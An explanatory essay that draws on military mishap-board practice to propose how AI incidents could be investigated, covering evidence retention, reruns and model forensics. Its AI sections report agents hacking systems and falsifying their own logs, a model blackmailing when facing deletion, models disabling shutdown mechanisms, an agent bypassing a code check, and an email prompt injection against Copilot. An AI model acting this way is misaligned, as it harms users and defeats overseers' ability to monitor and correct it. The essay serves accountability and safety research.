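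On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. The members had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation inside US telephone companies, and never finished. The department could dismiss them by letter because an executive order had created the board, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

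### The review-board bills of autumn 2026

Congress is now considering replacements. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a body closely modelled on the NTSB. The Senate would confirm its five members, who would serve five-year terms, and at most three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault and would work separately from regulators' enforcement.

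The bill covers hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses (hacks that were "narrowly averted"). This is a sensible but narrow start. The board would have no obvious role if a hospital's triage tool ranked a dying patient too low, or if an agent deleted a car-rental company's database with credentials it already had. Even after the break-in at Hugging Face, people would argue about whether a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure.

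A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages*. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Support from both parties matters a good deal because of how the last board ended.

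The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of 26 House members formed the same week, has a looser idea. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want developers, independent experts and officials to meet after an AI security incident and brief lawmakers. This could be quick and would need few new institutions. But the developer would be helping to explain its own failure, and a briefing is much easier to influence than an investigation.

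### Who should convene and pay for an AI inquiry

If an AI company followed the Air Force's arrangement as closely as possible, the executive in charge of the product would order the inquiry and receive the result. That executive probably also approved the launch, so it would be better to give the job to someone who had no part in the release and to let the head of safety take over a case, as the Air Force's chief of safety can. If the chief executive set the launch date, a committee of the company's directors should convene the inquiry. When many people die or an agent attacks outsiders, the inquiry needs a convener from outside the company.

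Choosing an investigator is harder when a failure involves more than one company. When a contractor has an accident on Air Force work, the command that awarded the contract normally convenes the board, so the customer investigates. The equivalent for AI would be to put the deployer in charge. A bank or a large hospital group could manage that, but PocketOS, the startup that lost its database in April 2026, could hardly have run an inquiry into Anthropic and Railway. A developer and deployer could instead name an outside investigator in their contract, as they might name an arbitrator, and specify who picks one if they disagree.

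The harm may also occur in another country. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to the Australian prime minister, told his government on 10 September through a general email inbox. The victim was in Australia, but an American company had most of the evidence. For accidents in the continental US that involve foreign forces, the Air Force prefers a single safety investigation that every country supports, and allows separate ones where the law requires them. Governments could agree on a similar arrangement for AI before the next case.

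The Air Force splits the cost of an investigation. The host base pays for local support, each command pays for its own members' travel, and the convening authority pays for outside services such as hired equipment. Nobody's fee depends on the finding. An AI company that pays an investigator directly can shorten the contract or decline to hire the same firm again. A levy on large developers, collected before anything goes wrong, would avoid most of this problem. Control over the investigation is probably a harder problem than funding. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research already examine AI companies' systems, but Johnson notes that the companies control the scope, terms and timing of that work.

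### Who should sit on an AI board

The Air Force's list of members translates to AI fairly well, with one addition.

| Air Force | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| President | A senior person outside the product's chain of command, or outside the company |
| Investigating officer | A trained accident investigator, who could come from aviation or medicine |
| Pilot | Someone who has used the same agent for the same kind of work |
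| Maintenance officer | An engineer who knows the deployment: its permissions, updates and connected tools |
| Flight surgeon | An expert in the harm, such as an emergency doctor for a triage tool |
| Human-factors specialist | The same, for the people who supervised or relied on the system |
| Manufacturer's engineer (adviser) | The developer's training staff (advisers) |
| No direct equivalent | A researcher who can run experiments on why the model behaved as it did |

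The last seat will be the hardest to fill. Most people who understand how a leading model was trained work for one of a few companies, own shares in one or hope to join one. A strict ban on such ties might leave the board unable to follow the technical evidence. The Air Force's treatment of reservists suggests a workable compromise, which is to let them serve but check whether each person's outside job conflicts with the case. For AI, that check should cover shares, recent employment, job offers and research funding, including free computing time. An employee of a rival also has a conflict, which is why Adkins stood aside from the Microsoft review.

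In the longer term, a government could follow the example of Britain's permanent branch and employ investigators full time. Even a small group could build up experience across companies, and its members would depend less on any one company for their next job. A company's own board should also copy the rule on rank. If the inquiry might examine a vice president's decision to skip a test, at least one board member should be senior enough to question a vice president.

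### Powers to compel access

An AI board that investigates multiple companies needs a law or a contract to get their records. The Cyber Safety Review Board operated without either, but it investigated only a few prominent cases and could not compel anyone to answer questions. Contracts would work for routine failures if deployers insisted on them before buying AI systems. The worst cases seem to require subpoena power, because companies with more to hide are less likely to cooperate.

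An AI board should have the power to order tests of the model, as well as to subpoena witnesses and documents. To find out whether a model misread an instruction or had learned a bad habit in training, investigators may need to run the same version hundreds of times with the same tools and settings, and then change one thing at a time. They would need the developer's computers and some help from its engineers. Similarly, when air crash investigators need an engine taken apart, the manufacturer's staff often do the work at their own plant while the investigators watch and decide what to test. An AI board should also choose the tests itself and see all the results, including those from runs that the developer considers uninformative.

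## Preserving the evidence

By the time a safety board reaches a crash, rain may have washed away the skid marks and a flight recorder may have overwritten its data. The interim board from the nearest base is responsible for preserving such evidence, but not for explaining the crash. The Department of the Air Force requires the interim board to collect everything "regardless of apparent relevance", since nobody knows yet what will matter.

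### The interim board's first days

The interim board may not delay treatment of the injured or recovery of the dead to preserve evidence, and its members may not command the emergency response. Until the site is safe, they mainly watch and record what the rescuers move. Then they take control of the wreckage and let only people on a list enter without an escort. If a commander has to clear a runway early, the board films the wreckage in place and then films its removal.

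An interim board collects evidence that could be lost before the full board starts work. Fuel and hydraulic fluid leak away, so the interim board takes samples. A flight recorder that still has power after the crash can ruin its data in as little as 30 minutes, so someone has to cut the power, for example by pulling a circuit breaker. The board calls the Air Force Safety Center before downloading anything and ships the recorder as soon as possible. If the recorder has been under water, nobody may clean or drain it, and the board ships it in a container of the purest water available. The board also secures radar data, security-camera footage and recordings from other aircraft.

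The board's medical member collects laboratory samples and medical histories covering the 72 hours and the seven days before the accident. Preferably, a different doctor examines the crew, so that nobody both treats and investigates the same person.

The interim board separates witnesses before they can compare stories, because people remember an accident best shortly after it. It records each interview but asks only what happened or what the witness saw, and leaves detailed questions to the safety board. Commanders often ask for written statements before any investigator arrives, and the interim board keeps these with a note of how it obtained them.

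It also documents where each item came from and lists all impounded equipment with its location. At the handover, it briefs the safety board on the state of the evidence, anything the rescuers disturbed, unfinished tests and interviews, and what officials have told the press. Its members keep no copies. When the safety board later passes factual material to the legal board, it must include items that its own report never used, so it can't hide an awkward maintenance record by leaving it out of the report.

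### What to save when an AI system fails

The first person to respond to an AI system failure is probably an engineer who wants to restore service by restarting the system, going back to an earlier version or cancelling a credential. These steps are often right, but each can erase evidence of what happened. The company should stop the harm first, as the Air Force does. If copying the state of the system would take only a few minutes, the company should do so before repairing it. An engineer from another team could act as the interim board, making the copies and recording every change the responders make.

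Ezell and colleagues link three categories of evidence to causes, and these cover most of what the company should save. *Activity logs* record everything that goes into and comes out of the model and the software around it. *System documentation and access* covers records of how the developer built and changed the system, and the means to run it again. *Tool information* describes what the agent could use and what happened when it did. The table lists nine kinds of evidence, seven of which fall into these categories. Few of the nine have a standard lifetime, so for most of them the last column gives a likely way they could be lost.

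| Evidence | Category | Who usually has it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and run settings | System | Developer; the deployer may have the settings | An update replaces the version |
| System instructions | Activity logs | Developer and deployer, each for its own | Someone edits them, perhaps within minutes |
| Connected tools and permissions | Tools | Deployer, tool supplier and sometimes the user | A repair or the agent's next action changes them |
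| Transcripts | Activity logs | Developer, and any deployer that saved a copy | Often after 30 days, or immediately under some contracts |
| Safety-filter settings and decisions | System and activity logs | Whoever runs the filter | An emergency fix changes the settings |
| Deployment changes | System | Developer and deployer | Nobody writes down a hurried change |
| User reports | None | Deployer, or the users themselves | Users delete posts or close accounts |
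| Staff messages | None | Each company | Chat software deletes old messages |
| Records of the model's training | System | Developer | Staff leave or discard old data |

Transcripts have the best-documented deletion deadline. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives the same default for OpenAI's developer interface. Both companies also offer some customers zero retention, which normally means storing nothing.

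Some failures take longer than 30 days to notice. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent a tip like that under a 30-day schedule, the provider's transcript would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. The two-year period helps only if someone has already detected a violation.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an event needs investigation. The initial period would be longer for agents that, for example, help with financial decisions or can make purchases through a user's account. Because longer storage increases the risk to privacy, they propose putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving the complete logs only to investigators who ask for them. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible if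 no logs are retained, and suggest limiting who can have zero retention.

A deployer can keep its own record instead of relying on the provider's copy. The software that connects a model to its tools handles every input before the model receives it and every command before it runs. Darinor recommends using this software to record both in storage that the agent cannot rewrite. This precaution is worthwhile because the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in falsified parts of their own logs.

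A transcript can be misleading without the other records. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator who had the conversations but not the prompt's edit history might have spent weeks looking for the fault in the training data.

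A customer-service agent may give a vague answer because the order database refused its request. An investigator who sees only the answer may conclude that the model was careless, but the database's error code would show that something else needs fixing. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep error codes, a record of how the agent got access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the PocketOS case, these records would include the origin of the over-broad token and Railway's record of the deletion command. Users may hold other evidence, such as browser settings and the permissions they granted, so a developer should ask for it at the time of the incident.

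Ezell and colleagues show how much the public record can leave out. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices did not establish whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the written reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix.

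The Air Force collects training records and mission paperwork as well as wreckage. For an AI failure, the equivalent includes staff messages about the launch and evidence of whether anyone trained the people who supervised the agent. A company should suspend automatic deletion of such messages on the first day, before deciding whether they are relevant. Otherwise, investigators will have much better evidence about the model than about the people who decided how to use it.

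### The federal practices on evidence

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA issued federal guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The fifth of the guidance's ten practices is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence." Hoefer writes that it calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. It also calls for root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

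The agencies advise companies to prepare by opening a channel for reports from outsiders, who may notice an escaped agent first, and by rehearsing their response. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, which is a good reason to store logs on a system the agents can't reach.

Two of the recommended controls could destroy evidence if a company applied them carelessly. NIST, NSA and CISA favour single-use infrastructure (computing environments that exist for one task), partly because it makes unauthorised coordination between agents harder. When the task ends, the environment disappears along with any files nobody copied. The agencies also want companies to be able to terminate an agent rapidly. A well-designed stop button would save the agent's files and working memory as it cut off access, much as pulling the circuit breaker protects a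 flight recorder's data.

The agencies say their voluntary practices may also apply to deployers, and NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them. But nobody has settled which company must keep which record. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection, and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work.

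Contracts could settle much of this sooner. When a contractor's employee is reluctant to give a statement, the Department of the Air Force tells investigators to check whether the contract requires the contractor to assist with mishap investigations. A deployer could insist on a similar clause that states which records each supplier must keep and for how long.

### Rerunning the event

Crash investigators can fly the same route in a simulator, but they cannot put the same crew back in the cockpit with no memory of the accident. Investigators of an AI failure can come close to this if the developer has kept the model. They can give it the same task from the same starting point hundreds of times and count how often it fails.

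How many runs they need depends on how rare the failure is. If the failure has probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

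The last row shows a practical problem for widely used products. An assistant that handles a million conversations a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about once a day, but investigators who started each run from scratch would need about three million runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it. They can often save effort by restarting from a point in the transcript just before things went wrong, where the failure may be much more likely. This measures the failure rate only from that point onwards, not how common the failure is in ordinary use.

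By the same calculation, investigators who see no failure in 299 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They still can't say that the failure never happens or that the original report was wrong.

Testing a suspected cause can take many more runs. Investigators would need roughly 4,700 runs with a new instruction, and the same number without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that it cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using the usual 5% significance test. A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect.

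All these figures assume that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. Independence fails if one run leaves a file that the next run reads, or if a server fault affects fifty runs at once. It also fails if the settings remove nearly all randomness from the model's output, in which case 299 runs may provide little more evidence than one.

A rerun does not reproduce the original conditions if the developer has updated the model, a tool returns different data or the agent has different instructions. Investigators are then measuring the failure rate of a different system. If the failure does not recur, the update may have fixed the problem, or the rerun may have lacked whatever triggered it.

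Keeping the conditions the same in a rerun is hard. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post by researchers who study why models take harmful actions, lists the transcript and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum for a rerun. Even those may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. The researchers suggest having a language model imitate the services' replies. This is safer than giving the agent access to a real cloud account again, but an inaccurate imitation would also change the conditions.

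Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes for outside investigators of serious cases, either on the company's premises or through a special interface that exposes some of the model's internal workings. If a developer discards the old model, it cannot repeat the event, even with perfect transcripts.

### Telling a mistake from misalignment

Reruns can show that an agent deletes monitoring code in 4% of attempts without showing why it does so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the search for the reason *model forensics*. It distinguishes a *mistake*, in which the system causes harm without realising it, from *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly violates the user's intent. The two need different remedies. If the agent deleted the code because it was trying to speed up a program, a filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If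 it was trying to escape oversight, it may find a way around the filter.

The post collects ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test when it faced deletion. The prompt had told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. In another, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. They stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

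These cases are good evidence against inferring a motive from a single bad action. But the researchers chose them to make that point, so they don't show how often the benign explanation is correct. Some are also only partly reassuring. An 18% blackmail rate is still high, and another model acted recklessly because of an excessive drive to finish the user's task, which could still do serious harm, such as destroying a customer's database.

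A study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, shows how an investigation can proceed. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic error check to a code library and commit (formally save) a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and it often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

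The researchers then tested that explanation. A library with fewer errors produced fewer workarounds, as expected if the amount of work was the reason. When the researchers posed the question about a third person, the model never advised leaving the errors in place, which it would sometimes have done if it had mistakenly concluded that they should stay.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the model would try to hide its cheating. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, and a narrow review would miss the workaround. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers concluded that the model really was lazy, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

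They admit this conclusion could easily be wrong, since the model may have recognised the test or failed to understand the choice. The cover-up test has a more basic weakness because, by their own definition, a model that knowingly breaks the user's instructions is misaligned whether or not it hides this. An employee, for example, can ignore a rule openly.

Investigators using this method rely heavily on the model's written reasoning for their first ideas about what to test. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will need another source of ideas. More capable models may also misbehave mainly where an innocent explanation is available, which would make the worst cases the hardest to prove.

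An investigation can often recommend a repair before it determines the agent's motive. PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions whether its agent was confused or defiant. The motive matters more to the model's developer, which has to decide whether thousands of other customers can safely keep using the model.

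## How militaries separate the safety inquiry from blame

Investigators can often tell from wreckage that a mechanic left a bolt loose, but usually only the people involved know that the mechanic was on a third night shift or that a supervisor wanted the aircraft back by morning. Admitting such things could end a career, so the US armed forces encourage people to talk by keeping confidential testimony to the safety board away from the legal board.

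### Two boards for one accident

| | Safety board | Legal board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another mishap | Everything else, including claims, discipline and a public account |
| Order | First, with priority over the site, the evidence and the witnesses | Second |
| Members | Safety investigators and specialists | A president, a lawyer, a recorder (usually a paralegal) and specialists, none of them in a safety job |
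| Testimony | Unsworn and sometimes confidential | Sworn and never confidential |
| Basis for conclusions | The weight of the evidence and the members' professional judgement | The president's opinion of what is more likely than not |
| Readers | People who need the report to prevent military mishaps | Families, the public, Congress, commanders and lawyers |

After a death or serious injury, the legal board's president visits within 72 hours of the safety board's arrival to meet the families, answer reporters' questions and see the site. The president then leaves, because the legal inquiry can't begin until the safety board has handed over its facts and released its witnesses. Without this visit, the families might hear very little for weeks, because the safety board isn't allowed to give them information.

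The U.S. Air Force takes several steps to keep its safety and legal boards separate. The legal board's lawyer screens every item from the safety board before the other legal board members see it. The lawyer also gives them a list of the safety board's members so that they can avoid discussing the accident with those people. A legal investigator who learns privileged information about the accident normally has to leave the board.

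The boards' different standards of proof can lead them to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that a fuel pump failed, a 35% chance that a valve stuck and a 25% chance that the crew misread a gauge. The legal board's president could not name any of these as the cause, because none is more likely than not. A safety board could list all three in order of probability and recommend a fix for each.

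The Department of the Air Force tells safety boards that "cause does not imply blame". A board may not call someone's action a cause if that person performed reasonably in the circumstances. This standard is quite close to the test courts use for negligence, so a safety board does judge people to some extent, but nobody may use its judgement to punish them.

### A mechanic's statement and a flight recorder's data

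Suppose a fighter crashes after its engine fails, and a mechanic worked on that engine the night before. The safety board's interviewer starts with an agreement that offers no confidentiality, and warns the mechanic that the statement will go to any legal board and that the public may be able to obtain it. If the mechanic seems willing to talk on those terms, the interview goes ahead.

If the mechanic is reluctant, the interviewer stops and seeks approval to promise confidentiality. The mechanic signs a different agreement and a new interview begins. This time the mechanic admits skipping a final check and explains that the supervisor was in a hurry.

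That admission goes into the second part of the safety board's report, with the board's analysis, findings and recommendations. Anything the board works out from the admission is privileged too. The first part contains only non-privileged facts and goes to the legal board.

The legal board then interviews the mechanic under oath. Before the interview, its staff tell the mechanic not to mention the safety board's questions or the answers given. The board's president reads a statement explaining that the earlier confidential testimony stays protected, but the Air Force can use the new testimony for any proper purpose and release it to the public. The mechanic may bring a lawyer. If the board suspects the mechanic of an offence, it must first explain the right to remain silent.

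The mechanic can now repeat the admission, refuse to answer, or lie and risk prosecution. If the mechanic lies, safety board members may know it, but they can't tell the legal board because the Department of the Air Force forbids them to pass on privileged information, even indirectly. The legal board may therefore publish an account that the safety board knows is incomplete.

The process is simpler when a mechanic gives a statement without a promise of confidentiality. The legal board receives the recording, asks the mechanic to adopt the statement under oath, and can then ask further questions.

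The flight recorder's data are factual, so both boards get them. The safety board can also give the legal board an animation that shows only what the recorder captured. The animation becomes privileged if the safety board adds its own interpretation or anything from the mechanic's confidential account. Likewise, the safety board can share a photograph of a turbine blade beside a ruler, but not one on which an investigator has circled a suspected crack.

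An engineer who examines the engine may have to write two reports. The report for both boards can include an explanation of why a blade broke, but only the privileged report can include the engineer's conclusion that the broken blade caused the crash.

The legal board transcribes the cockpit voice recording and publishes the transcript in its report, after removing secrets and irrelevant conversation. The Air Force normally withholds the audio, and relatives must ask to hear it. *10 USC 2254* requires the service to release unclassified tapes and other factual material on request before the final report, if the report would include them and early release would not harm the investigation or national security.

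### When investigators may promise confidentiality

The Department of the Air Force allows promises of confidentiality in investigations of aviation, space, guided-missile, nuclear, directed-energy and friendly-fire mishaps. It does not normally allow them for accidents involving vehicles, small arms, explosives or chemical agents, or for accidents at sea or off duty. The chief of safety or the Safety Center's vice commander can make an exception if the accident involved complex or specifically military equipment and an essential witness won't otherwise talk.

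A pilot can therefore get a promise of confidentiality that a truck driver usually can't, although the board's deliberations are privileged in both cases. This distinction is hard to justify if the purpose is to encourage candour, because a driver who fell asleep at the wheel has as much to lose as a pilot who misread an instrument.

Only the president or investigating officer of a safety board or interim board can decide to offer a promise of confidentiality. They must base the decision on a witness's reluctance or apparent self-interest, and they may not make blanket offers. They can also offer confidentiality to foreign governments that hold evidence and to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment.

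The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) gives mechanics a more reassuring account. It describes investigators telling each person involved that the Air Force does not use privileged information for punishment, so that the person can speak confidentially. A statement made without a promise of confidentiality can serve as evidence for discipline, but a mechanic reading this account could easily conclude that every safety interview is confidential.

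A witness who lies after receiving a promise loses protection for the whole statement, including the parts that were true.

### Forbidden uses and criminal cases

Nobody may use privileged safety information as evidence for punishment, a reprimand, a poor performance report, a blocked promotion or a discharge. The ban also covers hearings on whether someone should keep flying and decisions about liability in claims for or against the government. The Air Force refuses to release this information under the Freedom of Information Act.

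The ban protects the mechanic's statement but does not give the mechanic immunity. A commander can still use other evidence to punish the mechanic, such as a false signature in the maintenance log or testimony to the legal board. The commander may not use the safety report, even to decide whether to hold a legal inquiry.

A service member who misuses privileged information violates Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers failure to obey orders and regulations. A civilian employee who does so may face discipline. The U.S. Air Force's *Privileged Safety Information (PSI) Cover Sheet* (2023) also warns of criminal prosecution, dismissal and civil liability.

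If safety investigators find evidence that a crime caused the accident, they must stop immediately and notify the convening authority and the Safety Center's lawyers. The convening authority decides whether and when they can resume. After a death, an inquiry by the Air Force's criminal investigators takes precedence until they rule out a crime as a possible cause. The criminal investigators receive the names of all the witnesses and all the unprivileged evidence, but not the confidential statements.

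This rule is much easier to apply to sabotage than to carelessness, because neglect of duty can be an offence in the military. If safety boards stopped whenever someone might have neglected a duty, they would probably finish few investigations. Under the rules, commanders and lawyers decide whether possible neglect should stop an investigation.

### The court cases and the statute

US courts first faced this problem in a case about military secrets. In October 1948, a bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the accident report. In *US v Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, which the justices had not read. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment.

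The safety privilege has a different basis, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). In May 1956 a B-25 bomber took off from Denver and crashed shortly after one of the pilots reported that a propeller was turning too fast. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the propeller's manufacturer and demanded the Air Force's accident report.

The court protected testimony that private parties had given in confidence, any conclusions based on it, and the Air Force's deliberations and policy recommendations. It did not protect the findings of Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the mechanics would have reported the same things even if they had expected a court to read their findings.

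The Secretary of the Air Force then offered the mechanics' reports with the opinions removed. The judges rejected this offer as too narrow. They said that a mechanic's opinion that the propeller was defective was not privileged, and that a court should normally decide what the Air Force could withhold. They sent the complete reports to a trial judge.

The Air Force's inspector general had argued that manufacturers' representatives would not find fault with their own company if its opponents could use their reports. This is plausible, but it meant Machin could not see anything the propeller maker's own staff might have told investigators in confidence.

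In the next important case, the privilege worked against manufacturers. Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured when he ejected from an F-106 in 1973, and he sued the companies that made his ejection equipment. The companies wanted the statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute gave to the safety board. Because the earlier ruling blocked them, they requested the statements under the Freedom of Information Act.

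In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Freedom of Information Act does not require the government to release confidential testimony given to military crash investigators. The Act exempts internal government documents that an opponent could not normally obtain in a lawsuit, and the court held that this exemption covers the testimony. Otherwise, anyone could get around the privilege that protects it in court by filing a records request.

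The justices assumed that the statements were privileged and did not rule on whether the privilege was valid, since the companies had largely conceded the point. Congress had several times failed to pass bills that would have written the privilege into law, but the justices gave this no weight because Congress had left such questions to the courts. A litigant with an unusually strong need for a statement can still ask the trial judge for it.

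The U.S. Code requires the legal board's report on an aircraft accident to give the investigators' opinion on the cause if the evidence is good enough, and otherwise to describe any factors they believe contributed. No civil or criminal court hearing a case about the accident may treat that opinion as evidence or as an admission of liability, so the board can name a cause without deciding who wins a lawsuit.

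### Do witnesses speak more freely?

The argument for the privilege is that people tell the truth more readily when it can't be used against them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1983), its brief in the Hoover case, adds that the privilege lets witnesses speculate and criticise colleagues or employers. The department argued that the public would gain little from disclosure, because witnesses who expected publicity would tell the safety board no more than they told the other board.

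The best evidence that witnesses tell a safety board things they don't tell a legal board came from Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice. He was arguing *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* before the U.S. Supreme Court in January 1984 (transcript, 1984). Alito said safety investigators had compared the same witnesses' statements to both boards in "hundreds of cases", using the legal investigation as "a sort of control group". He said the statements to the safety board frequently contained valuable information that the legal board had not heard.

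The justices doubted the comparison. William Rehnquist found it odd that people would say less after swearing to tell the whole truth. Chief Justice Warren Burger wondered whether one board simply asked better questions, and John Paul Stevens suggested the legal board might miss a subject the safety board had explored. Alito replied that people protect themselves when their words could be used against them. He said both boards had experienced officers and access to technical experts, and a witness who remembered a good question from the first board could volunteer the answer to the second.

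Alito's reply is reasonable, but comparing the two boards doesn't isolate the effect of confidentiality, because the legal board also comes second, requires an oath and can lead to punishment. Witnesses may also hold back from the legal board partly because they have already told the safety board what it needs to prevent another crash. If there were only one inquiry, some might tell it more than they now tell the legal board. Alito did not say how often the additional information changed a board's conclusions.

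Still, this is decent evidence that some witnesses tell the safety board more. The difference is probably larger under today's rules for witnesses who receive a promise, because investigators offer one only to people who seem reluctant.

The Air Force's inspector general also cited the service's falling accident rate in Machin's case, and the general in charge of safety investigations cited it again in Hoover's. This is much weaker evidence, because aircraft, training and medical care all improved over the same decades.

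The NTSB investigates accidents without a similar privilege. According to the U.S. Air Force's guide to joint investigations, the NTSB can't make witnesses incriminate themselves, but their statements are not privileged and the relevant parts go into a public record. The NTSB still has a good reputation for finding causes, so a safety investigation can work without privileged testimony, though we don't know how much more witnesses would say in confidence.

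Unlike the NTSB, military safety boards have no subpoena power, but the Air Force can order its own members to answer their questions. For these witnesses, the promise of confidentiality mainly encourages fuller answers. It may matter more for a manufacturer's engineers, who could otherwise refuse to talk.

### What families, courts and mechanics lose

Families don't see the safety board's recommendations, so they have little way to check whether the Air Force did what its own investigators advised.

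Relatives of people killed in ground accidents may learn even less. A legal board investigating such an accident sets out the facts but gives no opinion on the cause unless Air Force lawyers authorise one. The family of someone who died in a truck might have to infer the cause from maintenance records and witness statements.

The Safety Center may release the privileged findings of reports more than 30 years old, but not the analysis, recommendations or testimony. Safety offices can also remove the names, date, location, serial numbers and confidential statements from a recent report. The remaining findings then lose their privilege and can circulate more widely within the service. This doesn't work for a crash so well known that people would recognise it without those details.

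The secrecy also kept findings from people whose work they concerned. Aircrew commonly received confidential briefings on accidents, but mechanics had never regularly received the training required for access. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* reported that the chief of safety, Major General Sean Choquette, pushed for a change in August 2024 after maintenance-related accidents increased. Mechanics can now learn what safety boards found and recommended, but only if they complete annual training and choose to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

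An Air Force spokesperson acknowledged that the lack of training had been a gap in accident prevention. The lessons that did reach mechanics had generally come from their own base, which made them harder to apply across the service. The Mobility Forum argued that the findings would help mechanics understand why they do a task a particular way. This seems right, because people are probably less likely to skip a tedious check if they know which accident led to it.

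The moderator of a popular unofficial Facebook page suggested another motive, that the Air Force might be tired of accidents becoming public and prompting questions from Congress and the press. The service did not immediately give Air & Space Forces Magazine a copy of the agreement or say whether it was meant to reduce leaked photographs. Both motives could be real, but a mechanic who signs the agreement still learns more about past accidents than before.

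The courts had never required the Air Force to exclude mechanics. Its 2021 rules already let safety chiefs share findings, though not confidential statements, with officials who needed them to prevent accidents. The Air Force could have briefed mechanics years earlier without weakening any witness's protection.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The dead included British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives as well as Americans. The crew of the US radar aircraft controlling the airspace did not stop the attack.

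The public account of the shootdown came from a legal inquiry. The GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony by Congress's audit office, notes that the Air Force convened its accident board under Regulation 110-14, the rule for such inquiries. Witnesses had good reason to be careful because the board could not offer them the protection a safety board could.

Even so, the board looked well beyond the two pilots, which suggests that a legal inquiry can reach organisational causes. According to the GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the board investigated extensively, preserved its evidence properly and focused on command and control problems.

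The aftermath, however, was largely about punishment. A court-martial acquitted one officer. GAO reported that another officer received a letter of reprimand and nine more received administrative letters. Families and others questioned both the investigation and the disciplinary action, and Congress held a hearing in August 1995.

GAO then examined whether the inquiries had followed the rules and whether officials had improperly influenced them. US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* quotes the auditors' complaint that the Department of Defense had prevented them from interviewing key officials. The department believed that intervention by Congress would compromise the independence of military justice. The auditors' review, completed three years after the shootdown, did not assess whether the disciplinary or corrective actions were appropriate.

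One major benefit of the public legal record was that it gave outside scholars evidence they could not have got from a privileged safety report. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, drew heavily on the record for his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He argued that different units had gradually replaced written procedures with local habits, which worked until the units had to rely on one another.

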